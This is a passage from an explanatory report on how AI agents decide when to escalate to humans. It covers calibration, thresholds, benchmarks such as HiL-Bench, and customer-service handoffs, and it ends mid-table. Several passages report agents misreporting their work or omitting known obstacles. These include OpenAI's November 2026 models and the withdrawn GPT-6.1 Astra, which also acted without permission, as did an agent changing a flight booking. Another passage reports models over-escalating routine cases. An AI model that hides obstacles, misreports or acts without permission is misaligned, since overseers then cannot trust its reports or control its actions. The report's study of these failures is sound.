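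e should be the operator's error rate on the cases that the agent would escalate, which may be harder than average. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced a method based on this point, called learning to defer. Earlier methods gave a model a fixed penalty each time it passed on a case. Learning to defer instead penalizes the model for the errors of whoever decides next, whom it treats as a fixed decision-maker that training cannot change. In the paper's example, a model that is bad at spotting melanomas without pigment would pass these cases to a doctor under a fixed penalty. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should decide for itself, however unsure it is.

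Mozannar and Sontag showed that, when asking the expert carries no penalty, the ideal rule is to defer when the model's confidence is no higher than the expert's chance of being right on that case. They also showed why it helps to train the model and the deferral rule together. Suppose that an expert is perfect on one group of cases and a simple model can learn only one group well. If the model is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and may fail at both, whereas training it with the deferral rule allows it to specialise in the cases where the expert is weak.

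High stakes make it harder for an operator to improve on the model's accuracy. In the salmon study, the costs led the model to escalate many days on which it was probably right. The model was already right on 93% of the escalated days, so Yu and colleagues calculated that reviewers would have to be right more often than that to improve overall accuracy. In a check with simulated reviewers, the break-even point was between 90% and 95%. A reviewer who was right 85% of the time would have made the decisions less accurate, but could still have saved money by preventing enough of the expensive misses.

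### How miscalibration moves the threshold

All of this assumes that an agent that reports an 80% chance of being right is right 80% of the time. If its reports are too high by a constant amount, the effect is the same as lowering the threshold by that amount. For example, if the threshold is 75% and the agent overstates its chances by 15 points, it will act whenever its true chance of being right is at least 60%, and every case between 60% and 75% becomes a missed escalation. An agent that understates its chances by 15 points will escalate whenever its true chance is below 90%, and the cases between 75% and 90% become unnecessary flags.

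The loss on each misjudged case is its distance from the threshold multiplied by the cost ratio. At a ratio of 4, acting on a case ten points below the threshold, with a true chance of 65%, loses the equivalent of 0.4 of a flag. At a ratio of 50, the same ten-point gap, now at a true chance of 88%, loses the equivalent of five flags. A bias that hardly matters for routine work can therefore cause large losses when mistakes are serious. Shaikh proves a related limit on how much an escalation policy can lose relative to the ideal one, which depends on how well calibrated the agent is, and concludes that better calibration helps more than a cleverer rule for handing work over.

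### The thresholds models already have

A language model given no threshold still behaves as if it had one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families, and the models escalated at very different rates when told the same accuracy for a simple prediction rule. Working from records of real human decisions, the models predicted the outcome of loan applications, whether hotel guests would cancel, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. A fifth set, on ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a side check, and the models tested on it escalated most of the cases.

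In the first turn of each test, the model read a case and the rule's finding (for example, that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700) and made a prediction. In the second turn, it chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. Because the prompt supplied the accuracy figure, differences in escalation mostly reflected how cautious the models were, and much less how accurate they thought they were.

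DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated a model's implicit threshold by plotting how often it escalated at each level of accuracy, fitting a straight line, and finding the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% escalation. The basic rule gives the cost ratio that would justify each threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of a mistake that would justify it, in flags |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
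| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that the fitted escalation rate was still above 50% even at perfect accuracy, which no cost ratio could justify. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because several models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose, and a straight line doesn't capture this. But the gaps between models are far too wide to be an artefact of the fit, and neither model size nor family predicts them. The smaller of the two GPT-5 models was much more cautious than the larger, while among the Qwen models the larger one was more cautious. A company that swaps one model for another from the same developer could see its escalation rate change severalfold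 without changing its instructions.

None of the thresholds below 100% is wrong in itself, since the basic test mentioned no costs. The models' estimates of their own accuracy are easier to fault. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred these estimates by removing the accuracy figure and measuring how often each model escalated. If a model escalated 30% of cases without the figure and also 30% when the stated accuracy was 85%, they took 85% as its estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

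Averages can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments, yet its average self-estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%. Overconfidence and caution were also largely unrelated, so a team has to measure both. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, gave the highest estimates of its own accuracy but still escalated heavily.

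### Instructions, reasoning and training

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two of the models to the right threshold for a cost ratio of 4. They added the sentence "Implementing a wrong answer costs 4× more than escalating" to the prompt, gave the model more room to reason before it answered, or did both. The score is the share of decisions that matched the 75% rule.

| Model | No change | Cost stated | More reasoning | Both |
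|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone did much for Qwen. It made little use of the cost when it couldn't reason first. Reasoning without the cost made it more accurate but also more likely to act. Each change alone helped GPT-5-mini, perhaps because its lowest reasoning setting still allows some reasoning.

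Training worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio, and comparing the result with 1. The trained model made the right choice in 100% of tests for almost every combination of dataset and wording, including the film dataset, which was not in its training data. Its worst result was 98.3%.

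Without the accuracy figure, the score fell to about 84%. The model did the same calculation with a made-up figure, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 50 this did no harm, because any figure in that range is below the 98% threshold and leads to escalation. At a ratio of 2, any figure in the range leads to action. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, so the answer depends on the true accuracy, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. Training had taught it how to calculate whether to escalate, but nothing about its own reliability. A deployed agent rarely receives a trustworthy accuracy figure for the case it is handling, so the near-perfect scores show how well the model can follow the rule once someone else has solved the harder problem of estimating its accuracy.

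In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result. They gave ten models exam questions that the models could answer or skip. A right answer earned one point, a skipped question earned none, and a wrong answer lost a stated penalty of up to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models, including two that reasoned at length first, answered almost every question whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made no real difference. The most likely reason they did not improve as GPT-5-mini did is that they had to estimate the probability themselves.

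Wang, Zhou and colleagues also applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence themselves, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. On the hardest exam, at penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's score, but all the scores were still below zero, so each model would have done better by skipping the whole exam. Ordinary software can apply a threshold reliably, but it can't correct inaccurate confidence estimates.

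Developers may also set thresholds without intending to. *TIAR* (2026) examines a training scheme that gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. A model that maximises this reward will abstain only when it is less than 50% sure. If abstaining means flagging a human, the scheme treats a mistake as twice as bad as a flag, relative to a right answer. That ratio is far too low for most irreversible actions.

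### Where an agent's confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the agent for one. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks with three leading models of the time. After a model wrote a fix, a second copy of the model reviewed it and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but 35% of its fixes worked. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77%, and 22% of its fixes worked. Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61%, and 27% of its fixes worked.

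A team can correct an agent's overconfidence by collecting past estimates and outcomes and learning an adjustment, so that a stated 73% becomes 35%. This recalibration worked almost perfectly on average for GPT-5.2-Codex, but the model's estimates barely separated good fixes from bad ones. A working fix got a higher estimate than a failed one only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After correction, nearly all its estimates would bunch around 35%, and an agent with a 75% threshold would escalate every task. A team can use well-calibrated estimates to decide whether to trust the agent with this kind of work at all, but to pick out which tasks need a person, it also needs estimates that differ between the agent's successes and failures.

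Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs lowered its estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally for good and bad fixes, which recalibration could also achieve. The other two models' estimates fell further for bad fixes, which would make escalation more selective, although with 100 tasks the difference could be chance. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found stated confidence too high throughout, and treats it as usable for ranking cases but not as a probability until someone recalibrates it.

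A second source is the probability that a model assigns to each word as it writes. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) used these probabilities to decide when a small model should hand a single step to a larger one in simulated household tasks and simple grid worlds. The small model's uncertainty while writing an action predicted mistakes better than its uncertainty while reasoning. Handing over about 15% of steps was enough to match the larger model's success rate.

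In the household tasks, one small model succeeded 68% of the time alone, 77% when it handed random steps to GPT-5.2, and 81% when it handed over its most uncertain steps. Most of the gain came from having a better model take some of the steps, and the rest came from choosing the right ones. Any test of an escalation signal should therefore include a random baseline with the same number of flags.

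*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) shows that on long tasks, an agent can be perfectly calibrated about each step and still have no good estimate for the whole task. Suppose an agent gets 98% of steps right on 20-step tasks. If errors are independent, it completes 67% of tasks without an error. If the errors are all in 2% of the tasks, it completes 98%. An agent that calls a human when its chance of success is below 75% should call in the first case but not the second, though its accuracy per step is the same in both. In the paper's tests, on tasks of up to 50 steps, agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a forecast based only on the number of steps taken.

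Lin and colleagues also describe a limit on any rule based only on risk. Two tasks can be equally likely to fail even though a quick question would rescue only one of them. The rule for fallible operators can account for this only if e varies from case to case and is close to 1 for the task that can't be rescued. In practice, teams nearly always use a single value of e.

### Judging a system across all thresholds

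A threshold chosen for one set of costs will be wrong for another, so researchers often compare systems across the whole range of thresholds. The standard tool is a curve from selective prediction, the study of models that answer only when they are confident enough. It plots selective risk, the system's error rate on the cases it handles itself, against coverage, the share of all cases that it handles itself. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits the curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010).

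In an invented example, an agent receives 1,000 cases and would get 160 of them wrong on its own. We sort the cases by the agent's confidence, highest first, and let it keep the first 200, then the first 400, and so on, each time escalating the rest to an operator who is always right.

| Cases kept | Errors among the last 200 added | Errors among all cases kept | Selective risk | Total cost if a mistake costs 4 flags | Total cost if a mistake costs 50 flags |
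|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 800 | 800 |
| 400 | 10 | 10 | 2.5% | 640 | 1,100 |
| 600 | 20 | 30 | 5% | 520 | 1,900 |
| 800 | 50 | 80 | 10% | 520 | 4,200 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 160 | 16% | 640 | 8,000 |

Plotted with coverage running down the page, the risk-coverage curve looks like this:

```
                    Selective risk
Coverage            0%        5%        10%       15%
                20% *
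                40%      *
                60%           *
                80%                     *
               100%                                 *
```

If the agent's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, selective risk would be 16% at every level of coverage. The further the curve drops below that, the better the agent separates its successes from its failures. The cost columns show how the basic rule applies to the curve. At a ratio of 4, keeping 600 cases has the same total cost as keeping 800, because the agent is right on exactly 75% of the 200 cases in between. At a ratio of 50, the agent should keep only the 200 cases it is most confident about.

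Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) brought selective prediction to modern image classifiers in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They doubted that anyone could put a sensible number on the harm of, for example, an autopilot handing control back to its driver, so they let the user choose a maximum error rate instead. Their method searches a set of labelled cases for a threshold that keeps errors below that rate with high probability. On a well-known image test, it guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% confidence, while the classifier still handled almost 60% of the images. The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the labelled ones, which is hard to ensure for an agent whose users keep giving it new kinds of work.

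More labelled cases can also reduce how often such a threshold triggers escalation. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a model that compares pairs of AI answers and passes the comparisons it is uncertain about to GPT-6. With 96 labelled pairs to set the threshold, the model typically escalated 32% of comparisons. With 384, it escalated 13% because better evidence justified a less cautious threshold, and the risk was also lower.

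The area under the risk-coverage curve summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. In the example, the average of the five selective risks approximates this area and comes to 6.7%. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this measure gives too much weight to confident errors. Suppose ten of the errors in the fourth group had fallen in the first group instead. The area would rise from 6.7% to 8.5%, although the total number of errors is the same. Traub and colleagues prefer to divide the number of errors that aren't escalated by the number of all cases, including the escalated ones. On that measure, the same change raises the average from 5.6% to 6.2%. Their measure changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets.

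Both areas average over thresholds that a given team would never use. In the salmon study, a purpose-built risk estimator ranked the model's errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did, yet following the estimator cost 0.57 reviews a day, compared with 0.42 for confidence. Because a missed warm day was so expensive, the result depended on distinguishing risks just below 1% from those just above it, and the estimator had only about 100 errors to learn from. Areas are useful for research on new methods, but a buyer who knows roughly what mistakes cost should look at the part of the curve near the threshold that matches those costs.

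Where a missed escalation could be disastrous, many teams prefer to fix the miss rate and then find the lowest false-positive rate that achieves it. Here, the cases that need a person are the 160 that the invented agent would get wrong. If the agent handles 600 cases itself, it misses 30 of the 160, or 19%, and needlessly flags 270 of the other 840, or 32%. To cut the miss rate to 6%, it can handle only 400 cases itself, and the false-positive rate rises to 54%.

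Setting a very low target for the miss rate can remove nearly all the benefit of automation. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested filters for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. The filters passed uncertain inputs to a language model for review. Reaching a miss rate of 1% meant sending the model more than 91.8% of all inputs, and the combined system still blocked over 40% of the harmless ones. This was partly because the model had been tuned to avoid misses and rejected almost all the harmless inputs it received in calibration. A 1% target is also hard to verify. Even if a system misses nothing, a test needs about 300 cases that call for a person to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 1%.

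An agent that decides whether to ask without giving a probability has no threshold to vary, and so no trade-off curve. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) compared models on choosing which legal ruling to cite when the right one was sometimes missing from the list. Ordinary language models each gave one fixed balance between wrong citations and needless abstentions. Models that returned probabilities could trade one error for the other. At the same rate of needless abstention, two of them caught more of the unanswerable cases than all but one of the ordinary models. A team that expects the relative importance of the two errors to change should therefore ask for a system that reports a probability, and set the threshold itself.

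## Testing whether AI systems ask for help when they should

Evaluators can test even an agent that never states a probability by giving it tasks that no agent could finish without help and recording what it asks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, from the AI data company Scale AI, does this for coding and database work.

### Planting gaps in a task

The designers began with tasks that leading models could already do. Half of the 300 tasks require a change to a real code base, and the other half require a database query that answers a plain-English question. Annotators then planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary fact is missing, such as the definition of "quick" in a question about "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently. The remaining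 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in southern California.

Each gap had to block a correct solution and have a single right answer that the agent could neither find in the files nor guess. The designers ruled out common defaults such as three retries, because an experienced developer would guess them. They also required that the reference models pass each task at most 5% of the time when they couldn't ask, and that at least one model come close to a 90% pass rate when given every answer. An agent that can ask but still fails a task has therefore probably mishandled the gaps rather than the programming.

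Most gaps become apparent only after work has started. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to base its questions on the written request without looking at the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An agent therefore can't do well by asking a long list of questions at the start.

A language model simulates the human. It compares each question with the list of gaps and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question". Checked against human labels, this matching had 97% precision and 91% recall, so it wrongly rejected about one in eleven relevant questions.

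### Scoring the questions

The benchmark combines the precision of an agent's questions and its recall of the gaps into one number, Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which uncover one gap each. Recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.08 / 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would be 44%. An agent that asks too little also scores badly. If it asks one question that uncovers a gap and guesses the rest, it has 100% precision, 20% recall and an Ask-F1 of 33%.

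The designers also report the pass rate, the share of tasks an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. They measured it with all the information supplied, and again with some information missing and a human the agent could ask.

| Model | Tasks | Pass rate, all information supplied | Pass rate, must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
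| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Coding | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

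Every model did far worse when it had to ask. The pass rates are a harsh measure, though, because an agent must fill every gap to solve a task, and filling three out of four scores the same as asking nothing. An agent with an independent 60% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four in only 13% of attempts.

No model found more than 37% of the gaps in the coding tasks. The designers attribute this to models guessing, because general engineering practice offers a plausible default for almost anything. An undefined business term in a database question is easier to recognise as a gap.

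The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models asked the fewest questions, between one and two per task, and mostly worked from false assumptions. In one run, GPT-5.4 had information that a column called economic_resilience did not exist in the live database, but it built its query on that column anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, and almost two-thirds of those questions missed. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that it was stuck but still submitted an answer.

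The designers treat these patterns as stable traits of each model family, but some of the counts are small. They report that Claude recognised it was stuck in 45% (9 of 20) of the database runs in which it pursued the wrong goal or invented information, but it had no way to ask anyone for help in those runs. When it could ask, it recognised it was stuck in 8 of 20 such runs, which is better evidence that it could detect a problem without acting on it.

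All four models are now out of date. In the benchmark's fuller results, GPT-5.5 reached 53% on both precision and recall and solved 29% of the tasks. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led *HiL-Bench*'s public ranking with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%, while GPT-6 Astra had 65.3%. The ranking's scores appear to be pass rates, since GPT-5.3-Codex has 4.3%, which is close to its original pass rate of 4% and far from its Ask-F1 of 28%.

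Some older models score higher on the ranking than in the original results (Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38% on the ranking, up from 24%), so it is safer to compare models within the ranking, where the leader scores about double Opus 4.6. The best models now solve about as many tasks with missing information as the earlier ones solved with full information. But the pass rate doesn't penalize questions, so it can't show whether the newer models ask better-targeted questions or just more of them.

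### Training a model to ask

The designers also used the benchmark to train Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it received a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

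The researchers trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested on 30 unseen tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and pass rates all rose. Each version also asked better questions on the kind of task it was not trained on, though the gains were smaller. The training therefore seems to have taught something more general than which database terms tend to be vague. With so few test tasks, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

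These rewards also set a threshold for asking. In a task with four gaps, uncovering one earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55, while a wasted question loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the model's average reward whenever the chance of uncovering a gap exceeds 0.1 / 0.65, or about 15%. That may suit a developer at the keyboard. If the penalty for a wasted question were 0.55, the threshold would rise to 50%, which might be better for a busy expert who answers questions from a dozen agents.

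### What Ask-F1 leaves out

Giving precision and recall equal weight is also a judgment about how much wasted questions and wrong guesses matter. On the coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate of the four models but the lowest Ask-F1, because it asked the most questions and had the lowest precision. Under F2, a standard variant that treats recall as twice as important as precision, Claude would move from last place to second with 33%, behind Gemini (38%) and ahead of GPT-5.4 (30%) and GPT-5.3-Codex (27%). A team should choose the weighting based on how much harm a wasted question or a wrong guess would do in its own work.

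Ask-F1 also counts every gap equally. This is reasonable within the benchmark, where any one gap is enough to spoil the solution, but at work deleting a customer database is much worse than using the wrong date filter. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) comes closer to measuring severity. It tests agents on 69 families of tasks, drawn from real incidents, that involve running and updating software systems. It scores actions on the wrong target separately from actions that go too far. The researchers varied how clear the request was, how precisely it identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do.

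Across five setups of widely used coding agents, an unclear target was the main cause of wrong-target actions. Signs of how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect, although an agent that weighed harm properly would have become more cautious as the potential damage increased. Ask-F1 could not reveal this weakness because it penalizes every missed gap equally, regardless of the consequences.

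Questions also differ in how much they burden the person answering. A developer can answer "Should I keep the old file?" in a second, but might need a meeting to settle which customers a new pricing rule covers. The burden also depends on when in the task the agent asks. The scoring can reward agents for interrupting more often than real users would like. The simulated human matches each message to at most one gap, so an agent with three questions scores better by sending them separately than by combining them in one message.

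The simulated human is unrealistic in other ways too. It replies at once, has an answer to every planted gap and never shows impatience, so a good score doesn't show that an agent can cope with a late or mistaken reply. It is also less helpful than a colleague, who would probably answer "How should this feature work?" by explaining several things at once. The benchmark treats such a broad question as irrelevant.

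More seriously, every task contains gaps, so the benchmark never tests whether an agent refrains from asking questions when a request is complete. Suppose an agent asks four questions on each of 100 tasks with gaps, and three of the four are useful, so its precision is 75%. If a normal workload also includes 900 complete tasks and the agent asks one needless question on each, only 300 of its 1,300 questions are useful, and its precision falls to 23%.

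ClarifyCodeBench, another set of coding tasks, avoids this problem by including complete requests. *CONTRA* (2026) proposes a method for choosing which questions to ask and tests it on 419 incomplete and 80 complete tasks from that set. Questions about complete tasks lower the precision score, as do repeated questions about the same gap. But only 16% of the tasks are complete, so the score could still overstate precision in a workplace where most requests are clear.

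*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the human a larger role. The human can clarify the request, correct a draft, approve or veto actions, and step in without being asked. The benchmark runs each task at up to five levels of human involvement, from none to directing the work throughout. Its tasks cover customer service for shops, airlines and telecoms companies, as well as research, coding and bargaining.

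In one task, a customer wants to move a booking to the cheapest economy flights on the following day. Working alone, the agent never asked about the cabin, kept the original business-class seats and changed the booking without permission. When the human and the agent worked as equals, the agent found out which cabin the customer wanted, confirmed the flights and got permission before making the change. With the human in the lead, the task also succeeded but took 50% more turns. In one of the extra requests, the agent asked for permission just to read the booking.

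When humans and agents worked as equals, they completed up to 65.4% of the tasks that agents had failed on their own, and task scores rose by up to 36.7 points. Typical gains were smaller. Giving the human more authority brought diminishing returns and sometimes made results worse. Wu and colleagues found that the most useful kind and timing of human input varied with the problem and the person. They score how well justified an agent's requests are separately from the burden of the interaction, so a team can see whether an agent asks poor questions or too many.

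### Stops and interruptions in real use

Outside a benchmark, nobody has a list of the gaps, so Anthropic's study of Claude Code looks instead at how often the agent stops to ask and how often the user interrupts it, both of which a company can observe directly. Both become more common as tasks get harder, but the agent's stops increase faster. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to the software vendor Cosmic.

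Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common were these:

- The user supplied missing technical context or a correction (32%).
- Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much (17%).
- The user had received enough help to continue alone (7%).
- The user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing or deploying the code (7%).
- The user changed the requirements (5%).

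The closest measure of missed escalations in these data is the number of times users interrupted Claude to supply context or corrections. In some of those sessions, Claude could have asked for the information the user supplied. In others, Claude may have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing, or the user may have changed the requirements halfway through, which no question from Claude would have prevented.

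The interruption rate also depends on the user's experience. New users interrupt in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though experienced users more often let the agent act without approving each step. Experienced users are probably better at spotting Claude's mistakes, since it seems unlikely that Claude makes nearly twice as many for them. They may also set harder tasks.

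Claude's own stops are just as difficult to interpret. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches, which may be the user's decision or one that Claude should have made itself. In another 21% of cases, it stops to gather diagnostic information or test results, which is warranted only if Claude could not have obtained them itself. Product settings can also add stops, such as a mode in which Claude proposes a plan before it starts work.

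Research on clarifying questions confirms that how often an agent asks is a poor guide to whether it asks when it should. *CLEAT* (2026) uses IN3, a collection of vague and complete instructions, to compare methods of teaching agents to ask. Methods that asked about the same share of vague instructions often differed substantially in how accurately they decided whether to ask. *CLEAT*'s proposed method asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and made the right choice on 84% of all instructions.

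Anthropic's figures for its own staff are more informative because they include success rates. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If success had fallen too, the drop in interventions might have meant that people had stopped paying attention. But a more capable model could produce the same pattern without getting better at choosing when to stop and ask. An audit of those choices would need to cover both the turns in which Claude stopped to ask and those in which it continued without asking.

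### Obstacles the agent does not report

An agent can also fail to flag a problem when it finishes a task. Suppose a spreadsheet it needs is missing, so it takes the numbers from an older version and reports that the work is complete. The user could have supplied the right file in a minute, even after the agent had finished, but never learns that it was missing.

OpenAI found that the two models it released in November 2026 were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra, according to its safety report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the other alignment tests.

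This is a missed escalation in which the agent detected an obstacle but did not mention it, so better confidence estimates would not solve the problem. Evaluators can measure such failures by planting an obstacle and calculating the share of affected runs in which the agent's final report leaves it out. Reading one more sentence takes the operator very little time, so there is no good reason to accept a high miss rate here in exchange for fewer flags.

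Ask-F1 would not reflect this kind of improvement because it counts only the questions an agent asks during the task. An agent that guesses and then lists its guesses gets the same score as one that hides them. A benchmark could give partial credit for disclosure, since the operator can still repair the work, but that would be too generous for actions that nobody can undo.

Training agents to be persistent may make them less willing to ask for help. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, describes an earlier model that OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission and misreported what it had done. It was also less prone to "laziness", a tendency to put in less effort when a task gets difficult. OpenAI dropped the release. A test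 that scored only task completion would have counted the extra persistence as an improvement.

### Handoffs from chat systems to staff

Escalation in customer service usually means a handoff to staff, and evaluators have to decide what counts as one. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks, counts a transfer to a live person, a support ticket that a specialist will handle, and a message that a person will be in touch. Giving customers a phone number to call does not count. The check marks a reply correct if it escalates when escalation is warranted, or does not escalate when it isn't.

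Automated judges can also score handoffs wrongly. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared scores that human annotators and language models gave to conversations between customers and voice agents. In telecoms cases, the humans' scores for safe handling of irreversible actions were several times the models' scores. One difficult case was a locked SIM card, where the safe action is to transfer the customer to a person. The models sometimes credited the agent for handing over a risky action and sometimes penalised it for not finishing the job. A company that used such judges to choose between systems could end up with one that escalates too little.

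*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study at the British bank NatWest, reports high scores for handoffs. Its chat agent questions customers who report a suspicious or disputed payment and sorts their cases into fraud, scams, disputes and inconclusive reports. A separate component checks for signs that the automated chat should end, such as the customer wanting to stop or seeming vulnerable. It then refers the customer to another route, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team. Giving a customer that number might not count as a handoff under the definition in *SCOPE*.

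Atreya and colleagues tested the sorting on about 3,000 cases in which language models played customers based on old phone transcripts. The best model improved accuracy by 30.6% over the bank's automated phone menu. For handoffs, they used trigger phrases and test prompts, and precision and recall were both above 90% in every key scenario.

These handoff figures are promising but probably overstate how well the system would perform in live use. Trigger phrases test whether it recognises clear signals, whereas a frightened customer may give only indirect ones. The bank would also have trouble checking those cases automatically, because an automated judge agreed with human raters only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. Precision also depends on the share of test prompts that called for a handoff, which the study doesn't give. If half of them did, 90% precision and 90% recall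 would imply a false-positive rate of 10%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be about 16% if 2% of live customers needed a handoff.

Low precision might be acceptable here, since an unnecessary call to a specialist takes a few minutes. Missed cases are more worrying, because at 90% recall, one in ten customers who show signs of vulnerability would stay with the chatbot. A system for people in crisis needs a much stricter target, and its evaluators should report recall separately for each kind of danger, because an average could hide that the system fails to recognise the rarest and most serious kind.

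Health care needs similar tests. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 400-episode test of when five setups of open models escalate. The test makes controlled changes to the episodes, which should help evaluators identify the circumstances in which an agent fails to call a person.

Evidence from real customers is scarcer. The Alibaba study by Wang and colleagues is valuable because it was a randomised experiment. In August 2024, the company assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise an AI system on routine enquiries while handling other chats themselves. Another 345 workers handled all their chats without it. The data cover 680,676 chats, of which 5.8% were routine enough for the AI system to handle.

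On those routine chats, the AI system reduced the average duration by 16.8%, with no significant change in how often customers came back with the same problem, but ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. On the chats that people handled from start to finish, workers who also supervised the AI system finished 1.8% faster and earned ratings 0.09 points higher, apparently because they switched away from those chats less often. Across all chats, duration fell by 3.2% and ratings did not change significantly, so the overall average did not show the drop in ratings on the chats that the AI system handled.

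Chats that the monitoring algorithm flagged for frustration took 40.8% longer than similar chats handled by people from the start, compared with 9.5% longer when workers stepped in on their own initiative. These comparisons by type of escalation are weaker evidence, because Alibaba randomised workers, not escalations, and customers who become frustrated may differ from others in ways that the records don't capture.

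Wang and colleagues think workers put less effort into the chats flagged for frustration because they saw little chance of rescuing a conversation that had already gone badly. Pay may also have contributed, since Alibaba multiplied workers' pay by a quality bonus for most chats but paid by volume for routine ones, which gave workers little financial reason to spend time on a difficult customer. Even a well-chosen handoff can achieve little if the recipient has no incentive to make an effort.

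### How containment can rise while service gets worse

Companies that use chatbots often track the containment rate, the share of conversations that the system finishes without passing them to staff. It equals one minus the escalation rate. A rising containment rate can be a sign of progress, because each contained conversation saves a worker's time, but the rate also rises when a company makes it harder to reach a person.

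Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000 conversations a day, and 300 of them need a person. The company then raises the bar for a handoff.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Handed over, needed a person | 250 | 150 |
| Handed over, did not need one | 50 | 30 |
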